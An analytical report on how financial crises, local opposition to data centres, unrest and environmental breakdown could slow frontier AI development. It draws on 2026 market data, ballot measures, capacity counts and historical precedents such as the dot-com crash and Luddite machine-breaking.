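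The large cloud companies are already borrowing heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says their share of the bonds issued by financially strong firms has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years (Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*).

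Some of the laboratories that build the models lose a lot of money, so they depend more directly on investors. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

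Georgieva also points out that much of the money returns to the companies that invested it. Cloud companies invest in the laboratories, which use the money to rent computers from them. If a laboratory failed, its cloud company would lose both an investment and a customer. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that these deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI.

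### Where a downturn would bite first

Smaller companies that borrow to build data centres and then rent them out would suffer first. This began to happen in October 2026, when bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the best known, fell in price and two Australian data centre firms put off selling shares to the public, according to a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report (凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026)).

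Laboratories that run at a loss would come next, since they need new money every year, and the cloud companies would come last. Over the past year the cloud companies' own businesses have just about covered their capital spending, so if lenders refused them, they could as a group keep spending at roughly the present rate. But they couldn't easily keep increasing their spending, and frontier AI has relied on rapid increases to advance.

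A laboratory that had to cut back would probably protect the services its customers pay for. If it used 60% of its compute for research and 40% for customers, and had to cut the total by a fifth, taking the whole cut from research would reduce research compute by a third. Moderate financial pressure could therefore slow the development of new models more than the cut in total compute suggests.

### Investors' nerves in late 2026

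Krugman (2026), a Nobel laureate in economics, reported in *After the Bubble Bursts*, an essay published on 8 November, that shares in the large cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak. The price of insurance against AI companies defaulting on their bonds had also soared. He wasn't sure that this was the turning point, but he thought that if AI was a bubble and it burst, a recession would almost surely follow, probably a worse one than after the technology boom of the 1990s, and that unemployment would stay high for years.

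Official forecasters are less worried. In October the IMF predicted world growth of 3.1% in 2026, slightly more than it had expected in July, because AI investment was making up for the damage from the Iran war (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). It expected 3.4% in 2027, and 2.3% for the United States in both years. These forecasts already assume that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

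The IMF also modelled a bust, which it stressed was not a forecast. In this scenario, AI fails to raise productivity as hoped, American shares fall by 20%, and borrowing becomes harder. By 2028 the world economy is 1.1% smaller than it otherwise would have been, and the American economy is 1.8% smaller. Deniz Igan of the IMF discussed these figures in an interview with a Chinese business newspaper (葛 (2026), in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*).

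That would be much milder than a depression. If the American economy would otherwise grow by a little over 2% a year, it would be larger in 2028 than in 2026 even after the bust. But the IMF has become more pessimistic. In October 2025 its chief economist thought a bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis (BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*). In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a downturn in AI would reduce world growth that year by 0.4 percentage points (fnnews, 2026).

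The size of the American stock market is one reason to worry about a crash. Early in 2026, American shares were worth 226% of the country's annual output, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 20% fall would therefore wipe out wealth equal to about 45% of a year's output, compared with 26% in 2001. People who feel poorer spend less, which is the main way a crash in technology shares could hurt businesses unrelated to AI.

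The market may also settle without a crash. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes investors who still believe in AI but have started to distinguish between companies with different business models. Demand is also strong, at least judging by the third-quarter results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon summarised in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

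### Falling shares, falling investment and depression

AI companies can keep building after their share prices collapse, because a company loses no cash when investors sell its shares to each other. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds, yet its capital spending rose from about $19 billion to about $32 billion. It did lay off 11,000 people, and its capital spending fell to about $28 billion the next year. Meta could ignore its shareholders because it was very profitable and its founder controlled most of the votes. A company that pays for its computers by selling new shares can't ignore investors in this way.

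A fall in investment would affect AI more directly, though it would have to be very large to set the industry back far. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four big companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they halved their 2026 spending, they would still spend nearly 50% more than in 2024, and on better chips. They would keep adding compute, but the amount added each year would stop growing.

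A general depression would slow AI development more because it would shrink the profits that pay for it. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and American companies cut their advertising by more than half between 1929 and 1933. Businesses would also cancel software subscriptions, though some might buy more AI to replace staff. In a depression that deep, even the companies with the most cash would probably have to stop building.

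### Spending already committed

Cuts to AI investment made today would take a while to show up in AI models. A reader told Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that a burst bubble would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and both depend on exponential growth in investment. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. He added that shares could crash without investment falling much, though he found this less plausible than he once had, because capital spending had grown relative to revenue and more of it now came from debt. He also argued that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so cuts might take effect only a couple of years later, by which time new advances might have brought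 investors back. The reader changed his mind about how likely a downward spiral was.

Technology companies have already committed to large amounts of future spending. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its expected capital spending for 2026. It had also agreed to $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that hadn't started yet. Meta has promised to rent data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029.

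Suppose lenders stopped funding new projects in January 2027. Chips already on order would arrive during the year, builders would finish many of the half-built data centres in 2027 and 2028, and laboratories would then spend months training models on them. Most of the effect on the best available models would come in 2028 or later. If the slump lasted only a year, the effect might be hard to see.

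Companies that run short of money may not meet their commitments, however. A bankrupt data centre firm can't finish its buildings, and a customer in financial trouble will try to renegotiate. But the chips survive a bankruptcy, and a creditor who takes over a data centre has a strong incentive to rent it out at whatever price it can get. Companies that still had money could therefore get compute cheaply.

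### The dot-com crash

The obvious precedent is the collapse of internet shares in 2000. The ECB has compared the AI boom with the dotcom bubble, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and annual US venture capital investment fell by about 80% from 2000 to 2003. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, most of it still unused, and several went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing.

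Internet use kept growing through the crash. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main American networks doubled each year, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 two years later. The share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005. Bankrupt companies' fibre was still in the ground, and its new owners had paid so little for it that they could sell capacity cheaply.

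The companies that developed the equipment fared much worse. Lucent, which owned the research centre Bell Labs, shrank from about 150,000 employees in 1999 to about 35,000 in 2003, partly by spinning off divisions. This suggests that a crash would slow the development of new AI models but do little to stop people using existing ones.

AI hardware also ages faster than fibre, a glut of which could serve a growing internet for a decade or more. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, to be useful for about six years. A glut of AI chips would help the industry through a slump of two or three years, but many of the chips would be obsolete by the end of a six-year slump.

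### The 1930s

A depression doesn't necessarily stop technological progress either. The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) called the 1930s "the most technologically progressive decade of the century" in the United States. He found that total factor productivity outside farming, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% in the long boom after the Second World War. Productivity grew this quickly even though output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

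Field credits new roads, which made transport and distribution more efficient, and the growth of industrial research. American manufacturers employed about 11,000 people in research in 1933 and about 28,000 in 1940. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, first made nylon in 1935.

Other historians dispute the ranking. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) made new estimates that covered more industries and allowed for workers becoming better educated, and concluded that productivity growth in the 1930s was not the century's highest. The banking crisis also did some harm to research. Nanda and Nicholas (2014) found that companies in places with more bank failures produced fewer and less important patents, but that the national effect was small because many research-intensive companies were in places where fewer banks failed.

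The depression evidently didn't stop innovation, but this offers AI companies only limited reassurance, because DuPont discovered nylon with a modest team of chemists and didn't need to double its spending every year or so. The 1930s are a better guide to *algorithmic progress*, which means improving methods to get more out of the same compute. Researchers with little money for new chips would have a strong reason to work on better methods, but they would still need compute to test them.

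### AI's earlier funding slumps

AI research has lost its funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for a British research council, and the government then stopped supporting AI research at most of the British universities doing it. The American military research agency DARPA also cut its funding because it was disappointed by projects such as one on understanding speech. Funding returned in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by specialists. That boom ended after 1987, when the market for the specialised computers that ran these programs collapsed and DARPA cut its spending again.

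Disappointment with the technology did more to cause both slumps than any general recession. Useful work continued during the second one. Researchers had shown in 1986 how to train neural networks with several layers, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs was using one to read handwritten digits. But neural networks took more than twenty years to dominate the field, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

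Computers kept improving throughout because people bought them for purposes other than AI. According to Sevilla and colleagues (2022), the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with the general improvement in chips. AI researchers needed very little money to benefit from this. Epoch AI found that AI companies now buy most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. After an AI crash, phone makers would still pay for better logic chips, but customers outside AI would not buy enough of the memory and packaging to keep that part of the industry growing.

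### Research spending in recessions

Companies usually cut research less than other investment. American businesses spent about $291 billion on research and development in 2008 and about $279 billion in 2010, a fall of only 4% during the worst recession since the 1930s. Managers try to keep experienced research teams together because they are hard to rebuild.

But the average combines companies with cash and companies without it, which respond very differently. Aghion and colleagues (2012) studied about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. Firms that could borrow freely devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad times, while those that had trouble borrowing cut that share sharply in recessions and didn't raise it as much in recoveries. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) found something similar in American high-tech industries. Changes in profits and stock sales strongly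 affected research spending at young companies during the 1990s boom and the slump that followed, but had little effect at mature ones.

On this evidence, a crash would hurt laboratories such as OpenAI much more than Google, which funds its research from advertising and cloud services. Google might gain, since it could hire its rivals' researchers. Frontier AI would advance more slowly, and fewer companies would compete to develop it. That could weaken the commercial race, at least inside the United States.

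### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Some people doubt that governments would let a crash continue without intervening. American officials see AI as a contest with China, and they have already used public money to protect strategic industries. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker Intel, for $8.9 billion. China set up a state chip fund worth about $47 billion in 2024. If private investment collapsed in America while the Chinese state kept spending, Washington would face intense pressure to step in.

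The case against a government rescue is mainly about scale. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网. That averages about 3.6% of national output a year, whereas NASA never received as much as 1%, even at the height of the Moon programme. In the financial crisis of 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies, and the government eventually recovered most of what it spent. AI on the present scale would need about $700 billion every year. The government would also have to raise the money in a recession, when tax revenue falls, for some of the richest companies in the world. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other companies would take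 the place of any that failed.

A government could do a lot without replacing all the private money. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year, which is large but well within the means of a state that regards AI as vital to its defence. The government could also guarantee loans to keep private lenders lending. Guarantees work if lenders have merely panicked, but much less well if customers won't pay enough for AI to cover its cost, because taxpayers then end up with the debts.

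A cheap rescue can keep a bankrupt company's infrastructure running, as it did for the satellite telephone company Iridium. Its backers spent about $5 billion on a network of satellites, and it went bankrupt in 1999, nine months after opening for business. New owners bought it for about $25 million, and the American military, which found the phones useful, signed a two-year contract worth $72 million. The satellites kept working, and the company didn't start launching their replacements until 2017.

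A rescue of AI would probably look similar. Existing chips would keep running and one or two laboratories would keep training models for the state, but without private investors, compute would grow far more slowly. The rescue would also give governments more control over the surviving laboratories. How threatened governments felt by their rivals would largely determine whether they used that control to make developers more careful or to hurry them.

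## How far public opposition and unrest slow AI development

The public can refuse AI companies land, water, power and permits, though it has little control over how much money they raise. In 2026 many communities in the United States refused these to the data centres that house AI chips. So far this hasn't delayed much of the construction due in 2027, but the plans for 2028 are less secure.

### The American backlash

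Most of the opposition is local. US cities and counties adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums on data centers between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Most of the moratoriums, which temporarily halt approvals, are meant to give officials time to write rules (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

People object mainly to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Some also fear for their jobs or distrust big technology companies. Few of these restrictions are meant to make AI safer.

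New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the law firm Foley (2026) notes that her order sets no deadline. By then, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill.

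By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured limits (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Forty-one of those votes took place on 3 November. They produced five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026).

The votes are better evidence of public feeling than of lost computing power. Boise, Idaho, banned "mega data centers" a week after the election, when it had no applications for any (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but builders started work on it weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). In June, however, voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a ban by 86% to 14%, stopping at least one project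 that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

### Why the counts disagree

Several groups have tried to count the data center projects disrupted by opposition. Heatmap counts projects that developers cancelled after local opposition, and CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* gives Heatmap's total for 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* also includes delayed projects, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a third count, by Relae.

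The research firm SemiAnalysis examined data center projects in places with local moratoriums and found that only three US projects would open late as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Projects cancelled, 2025 | 25 projects, at least 4.7 gigawatts |
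| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, January–March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Projects blocked or delayed, April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | Projects cancelled, July–September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | Projects likely to open late because of a local moratorium, October 2026 | 3 projects, 2.3 gigawatts out of 21 |

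SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027, so 2.3 gigawatts is about 6% of a year's construction.

The dollar figures look much larger partly because data centres are so expensive. SpaceX's proposed site at Starbase in Texas would cost $24 billion and have a power plant of about 750 megawatts, or $32 billion a gigawatt. At that price, Relae's $64 billion is about two gigawatts. If cancellations continued at the same rate for a year, they would remove about eight gigawatts, which is a lot more than SemiAnalysis found but still only about a fifth of what is due in 2027.

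The two counts also cover different projects. Local governments refused seven of the sixteen projects in Relae's count and ruled out four more through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. A council can refuse a project without having a moratorium, so SemiAnalysis's count would miss many of these. A moratorium often doesn't affect the projects in its area, because they already have their permits or won't need the next one until the moratorium ends.

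Many cancelled projects might not have gone ahead anyway. Developers often apply in several places before they have customers or a power supply. In Texas, developers had asked the grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, of which about 311 would never become real demand, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026).

This also explains most of the disagreement between SemiAnalysis and Sightline Climate. Sightline had warned that half of the projects due in 2026 could be late, and found that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts planned in the United States were under construction. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis rejected that conclusion. According to Huxiu, satellite images showed the two largest cloud companies building more than 5 gigawatts for their own use alone, and SemiAnalysis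 had changed its forecast for the big companies' own data centres by just 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis did find some serious delays, including a New Mexico project that had slipped from 2026 to 2029.

SemiAnalysis's method is better for estimating how much computing power AI companies will have next year, because SemiAnalysis checks whether each project is under way. But the company sells its full data to investors, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The cancellation counts are more useful as a warning about later years, since most of the projects that communities stop are at an early stage.

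### Texas and the plans for 2028

*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the datacenter capacity due in the leading states in 2027 was already under construction by November. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add another 62 gigawatts in 2028, almost 30% of it in Texas. Builders haven't started on most of the 2028 capacity.

In September the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centres. Some projects still got construction permits through an automated filing system until campaigners noticed. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again after an eight-week freeze, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

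His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents, and new Texas laws generally won't take effect until September. A second freeze could therefore last more than seven months. However, developers have until January to get permits, and Hinojosa has been trying to reassure business since she won.

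Before the election, Barkin and colleagues worked out what would happen if candidates who favoured a pause won in every state where one was running. Those states had about 30 gigawatts planned for 2028. Even if all of it were delayed to later years, the country would still add about 32 gigawatts in 2028, not much less than in 2027. In this bad case for the industry, total capacity would keep growing, but yearly additions would stop increasing. AI companies could soften the slowdown by giving research a larger share of the computers they had.

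### Where blocked projects go

A developer blocked in one town can try another. Huxiu reports that the largest companies already protect themselves by choosing places with friendly governments. Texas was the most obvious choice until its freeze. Abroad, Southeast Asia wants to become a centre for the industry, and Malaysia has attracted a lot of investment. When mayors around the world agreed a pact on data centres in June, no Southeast Asian city had joined, according to Fortune (2026). Some cities said national policy prevented them from joining.

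It is hard to tell how many projects move, because a company that drops one site and expands another rarely says that the second replaces the first. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that blocked spending relocates, but its evidence is thin and Iceotope sells cooling equipment to data centres.

Bitcoin mining, which also uses warehouses full of computers, offers a clearer case. Researchers can estimate its total computing power from public data, and in April 2021 China had about 46% of it. China banned mining over the next two months, and the world total fell by about half. By December the total had fully recovered, as miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and some carried on secretly in China. AI developers couldn't move as quickly, because their chips need special cooling and very fast connections, and a new data centre takes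 a year or two to build. But the recovery suggests that a ban by one country, even a very large one, delays computing more than it prevents it.

The new sites may well have weaker oversight of pollution. Kazakhstan's miners relied on a grid that burned mostly coal, and they helped cause power shortages. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that communities that accept data centres need protection too, and mentions xAI's site in Memphis, where people already at high risk of cancer feared fumes from its gas turbines.

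Oversight of the AI itself depends less on where the data center is. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to the companies that develop the models, so they can't avoid it by training the models in Texas. Moving a data center abroad matters more, because it might make model weights easier for foreign spies to steal and would spread the chips among more governments. Those governments would all have to cooperate if countries agreed to limit AI and wanted to check that everyone complied.

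### Strikes, attacks and disorder

There is much less evidence about the effects of unrest other than planning disputes. Samsung, one of the two Korean firms that make most of the world's memory chips, had its first strike in 2024. Thousands of workers stayed away for several weeks in July, but the company said production was unaffected. Chip factories are highly automated and can run for a while with few staff. A strike of several months might do real damage because memory is so scarce, but this is conjecture.

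A strike in the power industry could affect more companies at once. In early 1974, during a dispute with coal miners, the British government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. Output fell by much less than the two-fifths cut in working days, because people got more done on the days they had. Data centres already run day and night, so they couldn't make up lost time this way. But some new ones will have their own gas-fired plants, and a government that considered AI essential would probably exempt data centres from rationing.

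A few people have turned to violence. In 2021 an American court sentenced a man to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat against its staff. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and somebody else fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. None of these incidents is known to have delayed a model. They are more likely to make companies secretive and discredit peaceful opponents.

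AI hasn't yet caused mass unemployment, so nobody knows how much unrest that would bring. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, found that between 1919 and 2008 European countries had more riots, strikes and demonstrations when governments cut spending. There might be little unrest if the state supported people who lost their jobs generously, but there could be a great deal if tax revenue collapsed and the state cut benefits. Like other shocks that AI provokes, any unrest would probably come late in AI's development.

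A breakdown of public order could shut down computers even if nobody attacked them. In January 2022, protests in Kazakhstan over fuel prices turned violent and the government cut off the internet. Kazakhstan then did about 18% of the world's bitcoin mining, and global mining fell by roughly an eighth almost at once, then recovered within weeks. For disorder to hold back frontier AI for years, it would have to last that long in the United States or in the countries that make the chips, and no rich country has had such prolonged disorder in recent decades.

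### Machine-breaking in Britain

The best-known violent resistance to new technology began in the English Midlands in 1811, when bands of textile workers who claimed to follow a "General Ludd" broke into workshops and smashed machines. In Nottinghamshire they smashed knitting frames, a kind of machine that was already two centuries old. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings and hired people without proper training. In Yorkshire, the Luddites were skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, and the new shearing frames did threaten their trade. War had also closed export markets, and bread was very expensive.

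The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813. The machines kept spreading. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites figures showing that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then about a third of the men in the trade had no work at all.

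The Swing riots of 1830 had more effect. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England depended on threshing, which separates grain from straw, for much of their winter income. When farmers brought in threshing machines, the labourers wrecked them, burned hayricks and demanded higher wages, often in letters signed "Captain Swing". Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with the machines and found that riots were about twice as likely there. The difference was smaller where labourers lived near towns and could find other jobs.

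The courts hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Even so, Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale after the riots. Many farmers hadn't been keen on them, because labour was so cheap that the machines saved little money. Steam threshing became common only around the middle of the century, so the rioters seem to have delayed mechanical threshing by a decade or two.

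The state's attitude also mattered. Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), argues that British governments sided with factory owners partly for fear of losing trade to foreign rivals. In France, where crowds destroyed spinning machines in 1789, the authorities could not crack down. Jeff Horn, in *The Path Not Taken* (2006), thinks fear of the workers made French manufacturers slower to mechanise.

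Frontier AI looks more like the shearing frame than the threshing machine, because companies and the American government both want it badly. If people rioted, the government would probably send soldiers to protect the data centres, and construction would continue.

### Votes and riots

Lawful opponents can offer a company something in return for good behaviour. Under Hinojosa's terms, developers can build if they stop using secrecy agreements, hire licensed union labour and show that households won't pay more for power or water. Amazon and Google have already begun to drop the secrecy agreements, according to Barkin and colleagues. Strikers can bargain too. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on how studios may use AI in scripts.

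Rioters can't issue permits or inspect laboratories. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called some machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" because the workers chose their targets and made clear demands, but those demands were about wages and jobs at particular workplaces. Riots can also push a parliament into reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that places close to the Swing riots elected more supporters of extending the vote, and Parliament extended it in 1832. The rioters had no say in the terms, and most farm labourers didn't get the vote until 1884.

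So far, American voters have asked for conditions concerning utility bills, water and noise, which have no bearing on whether an AI system is safe. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a deliberate pause by halting large AI data centres until Congress passes a law to ensure that AI is safe. In July, Brookings found little support for the bill in Congress, partly because many members feared falling behind China.

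## How far environmental breakdown slows AI development

Heat, floods and drought already interrupt work at data centres and chip factories, though usually only for hours or weeks. Over several decades, failing harvests and expensive energy could also slow AI development by weakening the states and economies that AI companies depend on. The fastest slowdown would come from a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun and ruined harvests within a year.

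### Heat and floods at data centres

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which data centres have to remove. On 19 July 2022, when London reached 39°C, several cooling systems failed at once in a Google data centre there. Engineers couldn't fix them, so they switched off the affected machines at 6 pm, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. Most services were back the next day. A heatwave in June 2026 put Dawn, the University of Cambridge's AI supercomputer, out of action from 27 June to 6 July, according to OpenWeather's *Too hot to compute* (2026).

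Both failures happened in England, yet First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) ranks London as the second safest of 97 data centre markets. Engineers design cooling for the local climate, so an English data centre can fail at a temperature that is ordinary in Arizona.

Floods can shut down most of a city's data centres at once. *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025) found that 21 of Porto Alegre's 35 known data centres were offline after the Brazilian city flooded in May 2024.

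Estimates of how many data centres are in danger differ widely. First Street puts 79% of the world's capacity in markets with a high risk of flood, wind or wildfire. XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) examined 2,595 planned data centres and rated 154 (6%) as at high risk of physical damage, even assuming that builders took few precautions. In the United States, better design would reduce the share at high risk from 4% to 1%. First Street counts all the capacity in an exposed market, while XDI models each site. A data centre on high ground can be safe in a city that floods, so XDI's figure is the better guide to how many buildings a disaster might wreck. Both firms sell climate risk data, so neither has a reason to understate the danger.

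Disruption is more likely to come from outside the data centre. When XDI modelled 138 European data centres, the expected disruption was ten times greater once it included failures in power, water, transport and supplies. The average loss was still just under 2% of operating time, though XDI expects that to triple by the end of the century. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a company that permanently lost 2% of its compute would be set back by less than five days, and one that lost 6% would be set back by about two weeks.

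### When the grid runs short

Hot weather strains the power grid just when data centres need the most cooling. On 2 July 2026, demand reached a record 168 gigawatts on the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Breakdowns had also taken about 18 gigawatts of generation offline, compared with the usual 13, according to Hanson (2026) in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*.

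The federal government had given PJM permission to move data centres onto their own backup generators as a last resort before cutting off other customers. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended that permission, exempted hospitals and other essential services. PJM warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but Hanson reports that it never gave the order and that no customers lost power.

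Alexander (2026) says in *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis* that PJM did ask data centres to switch, and that people living nearby saw black smoke from diesel generators. Hanson writes for the body that oversees the reliability of much of PJM's grid, so his account of the order is probably right, though some data centres may have run their generators without an order.

Data centres on backup power can keep computing until the fuel runs out, which could happen quickly if a flood also blocked the roads. Drought can reduce the power supply too. Alexander reports that a fifth of French nuclear power stations were offline during the drought of August 2026.

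Ordinary shortages of grid capacity probably slow AI development more than the weather does. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes a machine that may lack enough power for years, far longer than a heatwave outage would last.

### Water for chip factories

A chip factory can use 10 million gallons of water a day, as much as a city of 300,000 people, according to SEMI's *Ripple Effects* (2025). Much of that water is purified to an extremely high standard and used to rinse wafers.

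Taiwan's chipmakers faced a serious water shortage in 2021. Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought* reports that no typhoon had made landfall in 2020, for the first time in 56 years, and that reservoirs fell below 5% of their capacity. In April 2021 the government cut the water supply to two science parks with chip factories by 15%. South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers' water supplies cut as drought threatens island's reserves* reports that the economics minister said production wouldn't suffer, and that TSMC planned to bring in more water by tanker truck. TSMC's revenue rose by about 18% in 2021.

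The shortage may get worse. Lepawsky, in *Climate change induced water stress and future semiconductor supply chain risk*, compared the locations of chip factories with projections of water stress. According to a summary in The Conversation, at least 40% of existing factories are in river basins projected to face high water stress by 2030, however quickly the world cuts its emissions. High stress usually means people withdraw at least 40% of the renewable supply each year. Factories in these basins will face strong competition for water but won't necessarily run out. SEMI found water scarcity already affected 16% of the 140 production sites it studied.

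Chipmakers can afford to compete. Moody's estimated that by mid-century, heat, water stress and wildfire would cost a chip factory near Phoenix several hundred thousand dollars a year for every $1 billion of exposure, or less than 0.1% (reported in Carrier Management, 2023).

Money helps less when a whole region's infrastructure fails. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, Austin's electricity utility told large industrial users, including Samsung, to shut down. Samsung's chip factory took more than a month to return to normal, and the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers. Floods in Thailand reduced world hard disk shipments by roughly 30% in the last quarter of 2011. These are among the worst cases on record for the computer industry, and both set it back by months. A disaster would have to destroy several of Taiwan's leading chip factories to set it back by years.

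### Who goes short instead

Rich companies usually get through a shortage because someone else has to use less. When Taiwan ran short of water, the government stopped irrigation on 183,000 acres of farmland, about a fifth of the island's irrigated land, and a rice grower told The Japan Times (2021) that TSMC and its peers "don't feel any of this at all". By 2023, rice farmers in southern Taiwan had been barred from planting three years in a row, according to Michigan Public (2023).

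Farms use so much water that, at least nationally, they can fairly easily free up enough for the computer industry. American data centres used about 66 billion litres in 2023, according to Eco-Business' *Thirsty tech*. American irrigation used that much in under four hours in 2015. But water is expensive to move, so plentiful water elsewhere does little to help a farmer who shares a dry river basin with a data centre.

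Data centres' demand for electricity affects other customers mostly through higher bills. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of reserving power capacity for 2025–26 to demand from data centres, including ones that hadn't opened yet. People living nearby also breathe the fumes when data centres run diesel generators.

But governments can overrule the market. The order to PJM would have taken data centres off the grid before households lost power. If shortages became frequent, voters would probably demand more rules like this, and AI companies would have to build more of their own power plants. That would make computing more expensive, but companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year could afford it.

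### Failing harvests and weaker states

Environmental damage could also affect AI development through the wider economy. The most worrying possibility is that harvests fail in several major food-growing regions in the same year, because countries that normally import food after a bad harvest would then have nowhere to buy it.

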